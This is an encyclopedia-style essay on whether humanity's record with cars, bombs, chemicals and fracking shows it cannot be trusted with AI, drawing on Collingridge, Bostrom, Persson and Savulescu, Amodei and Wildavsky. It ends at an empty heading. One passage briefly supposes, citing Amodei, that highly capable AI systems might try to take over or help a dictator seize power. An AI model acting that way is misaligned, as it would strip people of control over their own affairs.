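# Can humanity be trusted with powerful technology? The argument from past technologies and its application to AI

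## What the argument claims

The distrust argument is that humanity's record with powerful technology shows it should not be trusted with more powerful technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners who want governments to slow or stop AI often make this argument, as do columnists and environmental writers. It is more about people than machines. Its evidence is what earlier generations did with engines, weapons and chemicals, and much of it would still apply if AI systems did only what their users told them to do.

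Writers who make the argument draw on different histories. Richard Heinberg, in Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026), an essay first published in March 2024, lists three missed chances. Americans could have improved public transit early in the twentieth century to hold back the car, governments might have headed off the atomic bomb, and precautionary rules could later have kept toxic chemicals from spreading. With AI, Heinberg writes, "we have one more chance." Dave Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, blames the pursuit of economic growth, which has driven many species to the brink of extinction, and fears that a machine cleverer than people could marginalize humanity in the same way. Dobie (2026), in the *Newsday* column *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, begins with nuclear weapons but grants that treaties and the fear of mutual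 destruction have managed the threat so far.

### The premises

Without the particular cases, the argument runs like this:

1. Powerful technologies have repeatedly spread before people understood their risks.
2. People went on using them until a forced limit stopped them.
3. AI is a technology of this kind, but with larger stakes.
4. So AI should not be entrusted to humanity as it now is.

A limit is forced when something outside the activity stops it, such as the resource running out, a disaster, a law or a loss of profit. The opposite is a limit chosen in advance. For example, a household might turn the thermostat down in October to make its oil last, rather than heat as usual until the tank is empty.

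The slaughter of the American bison is one example of the pattern. By 1872 three railroads had reached the bison country of the Great Plains. *The End of the Buffalo Hunt* recounts how hunters killed millions of the animals only for their hides, which made unusually durable belts. The slaughter ended when almost no bison were left.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure, cracking it so that oil and gas flow out. Drilling companies expanded its use across much of the United States from the 2000s, while scientists and regulators were still working out how it affected water and air. The companies still use it today.

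The word "forced" in the second premise is ambiguous. The argument lists law as a forced limit, and a ban is forced on a drilling company, but the society that passes the ban chooses it. If every law counts as a forced limit, the claim that people never stop until something forces them is close to true by definition, because only an industry that gave up its business unasked could refute it. A fairer test would count a law as a forced limit if it followed the damage, and as a stop chosen in advance if a legislature passed it before the technology spread. Many laws of the second kind would count against the argument.

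The third premise claims both that AI is like past technologies and that its stakes are larger. These claims are in tension, because the more AI exceeds everything before it, the less we can predict about it from the earlier record. Some people accept the likeness and reject the larger stakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. Rollo's version of the argument needs AI to be treated that way.

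It is also unclear whether AI is a single technology. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson lists AI and fracking among labels that have each come to cover a loose collection of methods. He warns that arguing over a label can hide large differences in risk between the methods it covers. Most of the current alarm is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

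Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without two more. The first is that people will behave as they did before. *On Historical Thinking; Thinking about Technology* compares AI and smartphones with the arrival of horses and rifles on the Plains, but cautions against this assumption because the conditions are "not identical" and the past is not meant to be predictive. The second is that a forced limit would come too late. Late limits have often been tolerable. Parson describes a common sequence in pollution control in which an industry and its harm grow together while regulation lags and then catches up, but adds that this is a success only "if nature is sufficiently forgiving." People who fear that AI could end human control, or human life, believe that regulation would have no chance to catch up. Their version of the argument depends mainly on this second premise,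 which no count of past technologies can establish.

Another question is who should control AI if humanity should not. Heinberg wants AI stopped. Dobie supports audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block unsafe models, which means trusting legislators and inspectors over other people. Read strictly, the argument's conclusion rules out trusting the inspectors too, and is a problem even for a ban, since people would have to comply with it.

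### Three readings of "cannot be trusted"

The distrust argument has at least three readings, because "cannot be trusted" can mean different things, and each reading needs its own evidence. For example, a car owner might not trust a thief to return the car, or a learner to drive it safely.

On the motives reading, people know they are doing harm and continue because they gain by it. Letters, memoranda or testimony would support this reading if they showed that the people in charge knew of the harm and had an alternative they could afford. Evidence that those people honestly did not know of the harm would count against it.

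On the foresight reading, people cannot see the harm coming, however decent they are. The relevant evidence is a record of who knew what, and when. An early warning that proved correct is evidence against this reading, because somebody did foresee the harm. The question is then why nobody acted on the warning.

On the coordination reading, many of those involved would accept a limit that bound everyone, but none will stop alone. The best evidence for or against this reading is how the participants responded once a rule bound them all. If they complied and were content, their motives were not the main problem.

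Two conditions make the coordination reading plausible even where nobody is wicked. The first is open access, where anyone may use a resource and nobody can exclude others or limit the total taken. For example, anyone who waits for the blackberries beside a public footpath to ripen finds that others have already picked them. The second is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide on the activity. For example, Wittasek (2026) reports in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* that road traffic killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, 7,080 of whom were on foot. Parson thinks innovation typically brings immediate benefits to identifiable buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to arrive late and spread thinly over everyone.

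The readings are easy to conflate. Dobie uses the motives reading when writing that it takes "a certain moral depravity" to admit that one's actions can harm others and still refuse to stop. Dobie then supposes that AI companies will not give up their chance at riches and power "unless all of them give it up," which is closer to the coordination reading. Common Dreams quotes a line by the biologist E. O. Wilson that also combines the two: "We have Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology." The part about emotions concerns motives, while the part about institutions concerns coordination.

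Bad motives, poor foresight and failed coordination call for different remedies. If the problem is motives, the people in charge should lose the power to decide. If it is foresight, more research and a slower release might be enough. If it is coordination, a binding rule is needed, because removing one greedy company would achieve little if another took its place. A single act can fit all three explanations. A bison hide hunter who kept shooting as the herds thinned may have cared only about the money, believed there were more bison elsewhere, or expected other hunters to kill any animal he spared.

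### What people knew at the time

To tell the readings apart, one has to ask whether a harm was unknown, suspected but disputed, known but concealed, or known and accepted while the technology spread.

| State of knowledge | Everyday example | Reading it tends to support |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A parent gives a toddler a first peanut, and nobody knows of the allergy. | Foresight |
| Suspected but disputed | Two mechanics disagree about a noise in the brakes, and the owner drives on. | Foresight if the dispute is sincere, motives if somebody has manufactured it |
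| Known but concealed | A seller paints over a damp patch before the buyer's visit. | Motives |
| Known and accepted | Commuters drive to work knowing that cars kill people. | None by itself; coordination if the commuters would prefer a limit on everyone |

Disputed harms are the hardest to judge in retrospect. Parson points out that real disagreement is to be expected when scientists first identify a new way in which a product does damage. Because the finding threatens an established business, there is also self-interested advocacy from the start, some of it presented as science. An early dispute therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but a dispute that continues after the scientific disagreement has ended may be a sign of it. Parson regards the continuing controversy over the reality of climate change as mostly a fabrication by interests opposed to controls.

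Information can also be concealed without anyone lying. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe how a few experts can come to dominate a field, how one side can afford more expertise than the other, and how official secrecy rules shield supposed facts from criticism. A harm can be known inside a company but unknown to its customers. Humanity never knows or ignores anything as a whole, so a case that counts against a company's directors may be weak evidence about the public that bought the product.

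Known and accepted harms raise a different problem, because acceptance may be reasonable. Wittasek retells a thought experiment that Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, used in teaching new law students. An evil deity offers to make everyday life more pleasant for everyone in return for the deaths of a thousand young people, picked at random, every year. Almost every student turned the offer down. Calabresi then asked how it differed from the car, which was killing about 55,000 Americans a year when he wrote the story down in 1985. One could conclude that people are callous about the car. Wittasek concludes instead that people would reject any technology if they were told only about its harms. If so, a list of past harms that leaves out the benefits cannot show that people chose badly.

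### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of why understanding comes late is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. Collingridge sets two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*: people must know that the technology has or will have harms, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is still easy to change, its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are plain, the technology is difficult to change.

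Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted smog, leaded petrol or what mass driving would do to social life. By 1980 anyone could see these effects, but changing how cars were built and used was slow and expensive.

Change becomes expensive because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling describe a related mechanism from the book, the "hedging circle," whose main example is electricity. Planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners build again. Competition between companies or countries makes the problem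 worse, because rivals work on improving the technology they already share and stop looking for alternatives.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and his book advises preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. In practice this means keeping several options open and favouring many small units over a few enormous ones, even if this is somewhat less efficient.

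Croy objects that this advice cannot be followed if prediction is impossible. To pick the most correctable path, a developer must estimate the cost of monitoring for errors and repairing them, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. Croy replies that most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and certainty. People in 1990, for example, could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late." Parson reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that history clearly refutes the dilemma in its starkest form, though the tension between knowledge and control is real and widespread.

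The dilemma supplies much of the distrust argument's first two premises, but it also weakens what one can infer from them. If a technology's full effects only show once many people use it, then harmless technologies spread before anyone understood their risks, just as harmful ones did, so early adoption alone is poor evidence of recklessness. The dilemma can also arise without anyone being greedy or dishonest. It supports the foresight reading directly and the coordination reading through entrenchment and competition, but a case for bad motives needs separate support.

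Writers on AI policy have adopted the dilemma with few changes. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, uses it to frame the question of when to act. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma," in which capabilities advance quickly while knowledge about harms and safeguards lags behind. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds the "pacing problem," the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. One can accept all of this without concluding that humanity should not have AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and argues nearly the opposite, that the dilemma is not a universal constant but a product of human decisions and institutions, so deliberate regulation can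 address it.

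## The view that human power has outgrown human judgment

The distrust argument usually begins with a list of past harms, but one version does not depend on them. Its premise is that science keeps increasing what people can do, while their motives, attention and self-control stay roughly the same. If so, the same mistakes and quarrels do more damage each time, and the danger grows even if every past harm was bearable. Someone who holds this view can accept that engines, electricity and industrial chemistry have done far more good than harm and still fear the next invention.

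### Russell, Jonas and Sagan

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) in answer to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had described how science could make people happier. Russell feared that science would mostly help rulers get what they already wanted. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited the fierce hunger that wolves need when food is hard to find. In people, he was more worried about the instinct for rivalry: "Over-eating is not a serious danger, but over-fighting is."

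On this view, science is only as good as the purposes of those who control it. Russell thought those purposes were mainly evil in his time, and he blamed hatred and rivalry between groups more than private greed. He compared big companies to football teams, which could score many more goals by taking turns but would rather beat each other. If he was right, coordination is harder than it looks, because rivals may turn down a deal that would make both richer.

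Nuclear weapons made the worry more specific. In July 1955 Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Because a single quarrel could be enough to start such a war, it hardly mattered any longer whether most rulers had bad purposes.

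Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, based a rule of conduct on the same change of scale in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Older ethics dealt with neighbours and the near future because people's actions reached no further. Because technology now affects the whole planet and future generations, Jonas wanted everyone to act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life. He thought that when so much is at stake, people should give more weight to forecasts of disaster than to forecasts of benefit. If a forecast of disaster is wrong, following this rule can mean rejecting a technology that would have saved lives.

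The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the phrase "technological adolescence." *A Country of Geniuses* (Hagens, 2026) recalls it as the phase in which a species is powerful enough to destroy its own world but not wise enough to restrain itself reliably. The metaphor is more hopeful than Russell's image of dogs because adolescents usually grow up, though they have adults to learn from and humanity does not.

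### Why harming is easier than helping

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have made the most detailed modern case for this view, in work that includes *Unfit for the Future* (2012). *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) begins with their claim that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. Most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many at once, because that requires a group of people to be in danger and the reader to be able to rescue them.

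A human life depends on many conditions at once. Removing any one of them can end it, while sustaining it requires nearly all of them. A killer therefore takes away the victim's whole future, but a rescuer supplies only one of the many things that a future depends on.

The philosopher John Harris, the most persistent critic of Persson and Savulescu, rejected the claim in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. One of his counterexamples was vaccination, which can permanently prevent as many deaths as a disease used to cause. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and they think a deliberate release could kill as many far sooner. A release would also take less medical knowledge than developing a vaccine.

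This asymmetry concerns what people could do, which is a poor guide to what they will do. Millions of drivers could kill a crowd today, but almost none of them will. Persson and Savulescu point out that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from misusing their power over other people's lives. Their case therefore also needs the claims that science is giving small groups, and eventually single people, the means to kill millions, and that in a large enough population somebody will want to use them. If only one person in a million did, that would still be about 8,000 people worldwide.

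They call the worst outcome Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Harris objected that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him. But that saves the world only from that madman, and another may try tomorrow. No good act can match Ultimate Harm, because no one can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

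Persson and Savulescu conclude that technological progress since the mid-twentieth century, when it first made Ultimate Harm possible, may have been for the worse overall as long as people cannot handle such power responsibly. They do not say this about progress since the Stone Age. Even if they are right, this part of their argument shows only that a few people cannot be trusted, and gives little reason to distrust the rest.

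### Concern for the near and the few

In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) write that ordinary people care most about their children and siblings, less about people they merely work or trade with, and hardly at all about strangers. People also care more about a particular person than about a statistic, and more about the near future than the distant one. Persson and Savulescu think this is because morality evolved to help members of small groups cooperate with each other and compete with other groups. People in those groups could not change the climate or harm anyone on another continent, so they had no use for a wider concern.

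Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan, philosophers whose objections the paper answers, think people are more flexible than this. Some species of water flea grow armour only if they detect traces of a predator while developing. Powell and Buchanan argue that people similarly become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of threat, and widen their concern when disease, scarcity and conflict recede. If they are right, making societies safer and richer would improve people's morals without changing their biology.

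Persson and Savulescu answer that the widening has mostly been in official morality. The European Union's treaty requires its members to take full account of the welfare of animals, yet farms there breed and kill billions of them. The United Nations asked rich countries decades ago to give 0.7% of GDP to reduce global inequality, but only a few do. Persson and Savulescu also doubt that safety and wealth will ever make parents impartial between their own children and other people's.

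These examples show a gap between what people profess and what they do, but a principle that people only partly follow is still better than none. The evolutionary story may also matter less than either side assumes. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that the ethical questions are whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, and that its origin settles neither.

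### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues more from chance than from human nature. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom says this is because "we have just been lucky," not because policy has been careful.

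Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have led students to guess at the reason, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. Before long, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city. Physicists in 1933 did not know whether a nuclear bomb would be easy or hard to make, and none of their policies determined which it was.

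The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

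- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

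A black ball could cause damage in several ways, which correspond roughly to the motives, coordination and foresight readings of the distrust argument.

| Bostrom's scenario | How devastation comes about | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. | Motives, but only of a few |
| "Safe first strike" | Each power gains by attacking before its rival does. | Coordination |
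| "Worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons. | Coordination |
| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet. | Foresight |

Bostrom gives the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as a real example of failed foresight. American scientists expected the bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations correctly showed that it would not. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the calculation of the bomb's yield rather than the one about the atmosphere.

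Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

### What survival so far can show

Bostrom does not say how likely a black ball is. Suppose, for illustration, that each major invention carries an independent 1% chance of ruin. The chance of surviving 100 inventions is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The cumulative chance of ruin passes 50% at the 69th invention and reaches about 63% by the 100th.

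More than a third of the civilizations that took this risk would still come through all 100 inventions with a perfect record, but the next 100 would be just as dangerous for them as the first 100. To keep the total risk over 100 inventions to 1%, a civilization would have to limit the risk from each one to about one in 10,000.

A perfect record is some evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the risk. If someone starts by giving even odds to a world with no risk of ruin and a world with a given risk per invention, the last column of the table shows how likely they should think the risky world is after 100 inventions without ruin.

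| Chance of ruin per invention | Chance of surviving 100 inventions | Belief in the risky world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 27% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Survival almost rules out a 5% risk of ruin per invention, but it is only weak evidence against a 1% risk and almost no evidence against a 0.1% risk, which would still be frightening over a thousand inventions. The result also depends on which inventions count. If 500 past inventions had each carried a real chance of ruin, survival would almost rule out the 1% risk too. But inventions like zips and tin openers could not have ended civilization, so they should not be counted. If nuclear weapons and a few other technologies are the only real tests so far, the record is too short for us to learn much from it.

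The risk may also change over time, falling as people learn from each invention or rising as inventions become more powerful. Bostrom adds that the urn would be more realistic if the balls had textures that hinted at their colour, since inventors usually have some idea of what they are about to make. In all these cases, the past is a poorer guide to the future than the simple calculation suggests, though the future is not necessarily more dangerous.

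Near misses might be better evidence than survival alone, but experts disagree about those too, and the same close call can be seen as a lucky escape or as proof that the safeguards worked. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on a set of Cold War incidents, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe that the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

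### Amodei and Hagens on AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's idea to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity to an alien civilization says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

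Amodei thinks humanity is entering that phase now. He expects AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses" within a few years, and he asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They might try to take over, work for terrorists, or help a dictator seize power. Even if they did nothing hostile, they might put many people out of work.

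Amodei's explanation of why restraint is difficult is close to Bostrom's. He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will build it almost as quickly, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian governments would continue. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain at all. Quartz took this to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. In January, Amodei concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He wanted democracies to deny chips to autocracies and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully. By November, however, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* was proposing laws to pace the leading laboratories.

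Amodei nevertheless believes that humanity will pass the test. He points to the thousands of researchers working on AI safety, companies willing to bear costs to keep their models from helping bioterrorists, and the public's concern. He also writes that humanity tends to find the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute." This last reason is weak, because any surviving civilization will remember its narrow escapes as successes.

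Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and ecology called *The Great Simplification*, accepts the metaphor and finds Amodei's warning useful, but he thinks Amodei leaves out the physical world. A country of geniuses would need electricity, water, copper and land, and compete for them with everyone else. Amodei mentions water only to call the public's worry about it misguided, on the grounds that AI does not use a significant amount.

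Amodei and Hagens also disagree about what it would mean for humanity to mature. Amodei pictures a future in which AI has cured diseases and the economy may grow by 10 to 20% a year. At 10%, it would double in about seven years. Hagens doubts that such growth is physically possible, and he wouldn't call it maturity if it were, because he thinks every definition of wisdom includes restraint. He argues that if societies keep pursuing growth and advantage, more capable machines will only bring them to the planet's limits faster. He points to strained power grids and expensive metals, which show that growth puts pressure on resources but not where it must stop.

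Hagens thinks that ensuring courts, regulators and companies have the right incentives is a larger part of the problem than making AI models behave well. He wants agreements on AI comparable to nuclear treaties. Amodei also wants laws, but he says that whether humanity survives the test AI poses will depend on its character and determination.

### The remedies, and who would carry them out

People who hold this view have proposed giving up certain technologies, policing the world more closely, improving human morality and letting AI make some of the decisions. All of these face the same objection as inspectors and bans, because people whose judgment is in doubt would have to carry them out. Russell made this point about eugenics. Its scientific supporters imagined that people like themselves would run it, but in practice, he wrote, "a reform, once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen."

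Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for giving up some technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let small groups do damage on a scale once possible only for states, and he wanted people to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Bostrom thinks ending all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He does support giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth making bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones.

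Bostrom's version requires less of people than Joy's, since even a short delay might help and one scientist's refusal can contribute to it. But individual refusals do not have the same effect as a ban. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of publishing a dangerous recipe, the chance that at least one would publish it would again be 63%.

Bostrom argues that only far stronger policing and global governance could protect civilization against most kinds of black ball. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He also thinks it might have to be in place before the dangerous invention exists, because the warning could be as short as a few hours.

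Bostrom admits that such a system could make tyranny easier, and he does not conclude that anyone should build it. He offers three replies. Designers could split control so that several independent bodies must agree before anyone uses the system. A system that well-meaning people build in calm times might forestall a worse one that others would build in a panic. And some risk of tyranny may be worth accepting if the alternative is devastation. The first reply is the strongest because it relies on officials checking one another rather than on their being good. It is harder to apply to a world government, which would have no outside rival to check it.

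Russell thought a world government would come about only by force, perhaps through American domination, and would be cruel at first. He expected its rulers to become less tyrannical once they felt secure, but ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilization might be preferable to such a government. Neither he nor Bostrom considers in any detail how people might police one another without a powerful central authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many users of shared pastures and fisheries do this.

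**Improving human morality.** Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Russell had already imagined a similar scheme, in which a secret society of physiologists kidnaps all the world's rulers on the same day and injects them with a substance that would make them kind. But he wrote that the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, because otherwise they would prefer to earn titles and fortunes by making soldiers fiercer. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed*, raises the same objection to *Unfit for the Future*, arguing that the moral defects that make enhancement desirable would also prevent it from working.

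Persson and Savulescu describe their proposal as cautious, with biology as one tool alongside education and social reform. They also agree with Powell and Buchanan that such tools could help people follow the norms they already endorse. This partially answers Russell. Someone who wants to drink less can throw out the whisky in the morning, even if they could not resist it at night. Similarly, people who already believe they should care more about strangers might choose a treatment that helped them do it. The answer fails for people who have no wish to improve, and they are the ones most likely to use a weapon of mass destruction.

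Bostrom doubts that the remedy would achieve much even if people accepted it. He guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, because the remaining half would often be enough. Ordinary selfishness is no easier to overcome. He thinks a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population into a harmful practice. If people became twice as altruistic, it might take a saving of 2% to tempt them, so the change would prevent disaster only where the saving fell between those two figures. He allows that slightly kinder people might be more willing to accept stronger institutions.

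People also disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) reports that some philosophers see this as a fundamental problem, since people do not agree about right and wrong.

**Letting AI decide.** In a milder form of this remedy, AI gives people better advice but leaves the decisions to them. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* presents such advice as an alternative to changing people's biology. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI systems will help people anticipate and prevent the problems that AI itself creates. Persson and Savulescu went much further, imagining a "God Machine," a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity.

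In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether taking away the possibility of choosing to be good can count as moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that people would keep extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. Their reply addresses the objection about freedom but not the one about trust, because somebody would have to tell the machine which acts are atrocities, and the machine could not yet stop that person from getting it wrong.

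## The view that technology has mostly helped and its harms get corrected

Persson and Savulescu suspect that technological progress since the mid-twentieth century has been for the worse overall. Much of the evidence against this view comes from mortality statistics. Our World in Data's *Child mortality* estimates that about 43% of the world's children died young in 1800, 22.5% in 1950 and 4.5% in 2015.

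People who are reassured by this record usually believe that technology has done far more good than harm and that people notice and correct the harms. The figures strongly support the first belief but are weaker evidence that harms get corrected, because a large enough benefit can hide a harm that nobody ever fixed.

### The long-run gains

Child mortality has fallen by 60% since 1990, according to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026). Adults live longer too. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts world life expectancy at about 73 years. In Massachusetts in 1850, a newborn boy could expect to live 38.3 years and a girl 40.5, Wildavsky and Wildavsky report in *Risk and Safety*. World income per person, adjusted for prices, is more than ten times its 1820 level, according to the Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates of income.

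Wildavsky and Wildavsky also list what Americans died of at the start of the last century and at the start of this one:

| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 people, 1900–04 | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1,621.6 | 840.4 |
| Tuberculosis | 184.7 | 0.3 |
| Pneumonia and influenza | 184.3 | 22.0 |
| Typhoid fever | 26.7 | under 0.1 |
| Cancer | 67.7 | 190.7 |

Cancer deaths rose largely because more people lived to the ages at which cancer is common.

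These gains depended on political decisions as well as invention. By the early 1920s tuberculosis deaths had nearly halved and typhoid deaths had fallen by almost three-quarters, about two decades before doctors had antibiotics for either disease. Sewers and water filtration systems caused much of the fall in typhoid deaths. They are technologies too, but city governments had to decide to build them and make people pay for them.

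The latest figures on children also suggest that invention is not enough. UN IGME's *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), the United Nations' joint estimate, counts 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024. Proven, low-cost measures could prevent most of them, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). Yet child mortality has fallen by only 1.5% a year since 2015, compared with 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015. At the current pace, halving it would take about 46 years, rather than about 18 at the earlier pace.

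### Trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought societies become safer mainly by taking risks. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, repeats his example from medicine. A rule that forbids a drug until somebody proves it safe is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience.

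Wildavsky preferred resilience because he thought people were bad at guessing which dangers would prove real. Each wrong guess uses up money and attention, leaving less for the danger that arrives. He also thought that the same activity usually brings both safety and harm, so banning an activity for its harm also removes benefits that nobody has discovered yet. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a 1990 review by the sociologist James Short, quotes Wildavsky's test for a policy: "'Net benefit,' not 'no harm,' should be the criterion of choice."

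A made-up case shows how the test works. Suppose that a new medicine has a 90% chance of saving 2,000 lives a year and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people before its maker withdraws it. Three more years of trials would show which it will do. On average, the trials would prevent 500 deaths, while the delay would lead to 5,400, so releasing the medicine now is much better. But the answer depends on the size of the worst outcome. If the harmful version would kill more than 54,000 people, running the trials first is better.

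Wealth matters in this argument because it helps people recover from dangers they did not foresee. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by the writer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. *Searching for Safety* compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one that killed thousands in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year. But Los Angeles also had building codes that California's legislators and engineers had tightened after an earlier earthquake. The codes drew on experience but by 1971 served as anticipation, so the two strategies are harder to separate than Wildavsky's contrast suggests.

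Short explains that Wildavsky accepted prevention where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Where they lack either kind of knowledge, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. He also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

Short accepts that people can learn much about a technology only by using it, but he thinks Wildavsky infers too much from the historical record. Wildavsky reasoned that if society gets safer while new hazards keep appearing, new things must bring more safety than danger. Short replies that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just detected. He also partly credits governments for better health, because they monitored it more actively than Wildavsky's policies seem to allow.

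Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society, which does little to show whether the people living beside a leaking factory were treated fairly. Wildavsky also assumed that companies' short-term interests are compatible with the kind of learning that makes everyone safer. Short says this assumption has rarely held up when investigated, and that governments and unions cut corners too. If a company conceals a harm, nobody outside the company can learn from the error. Trial and error therefore depends on honest reporting, which often requires a regulator with the power to demand it.

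### Deaths from delay

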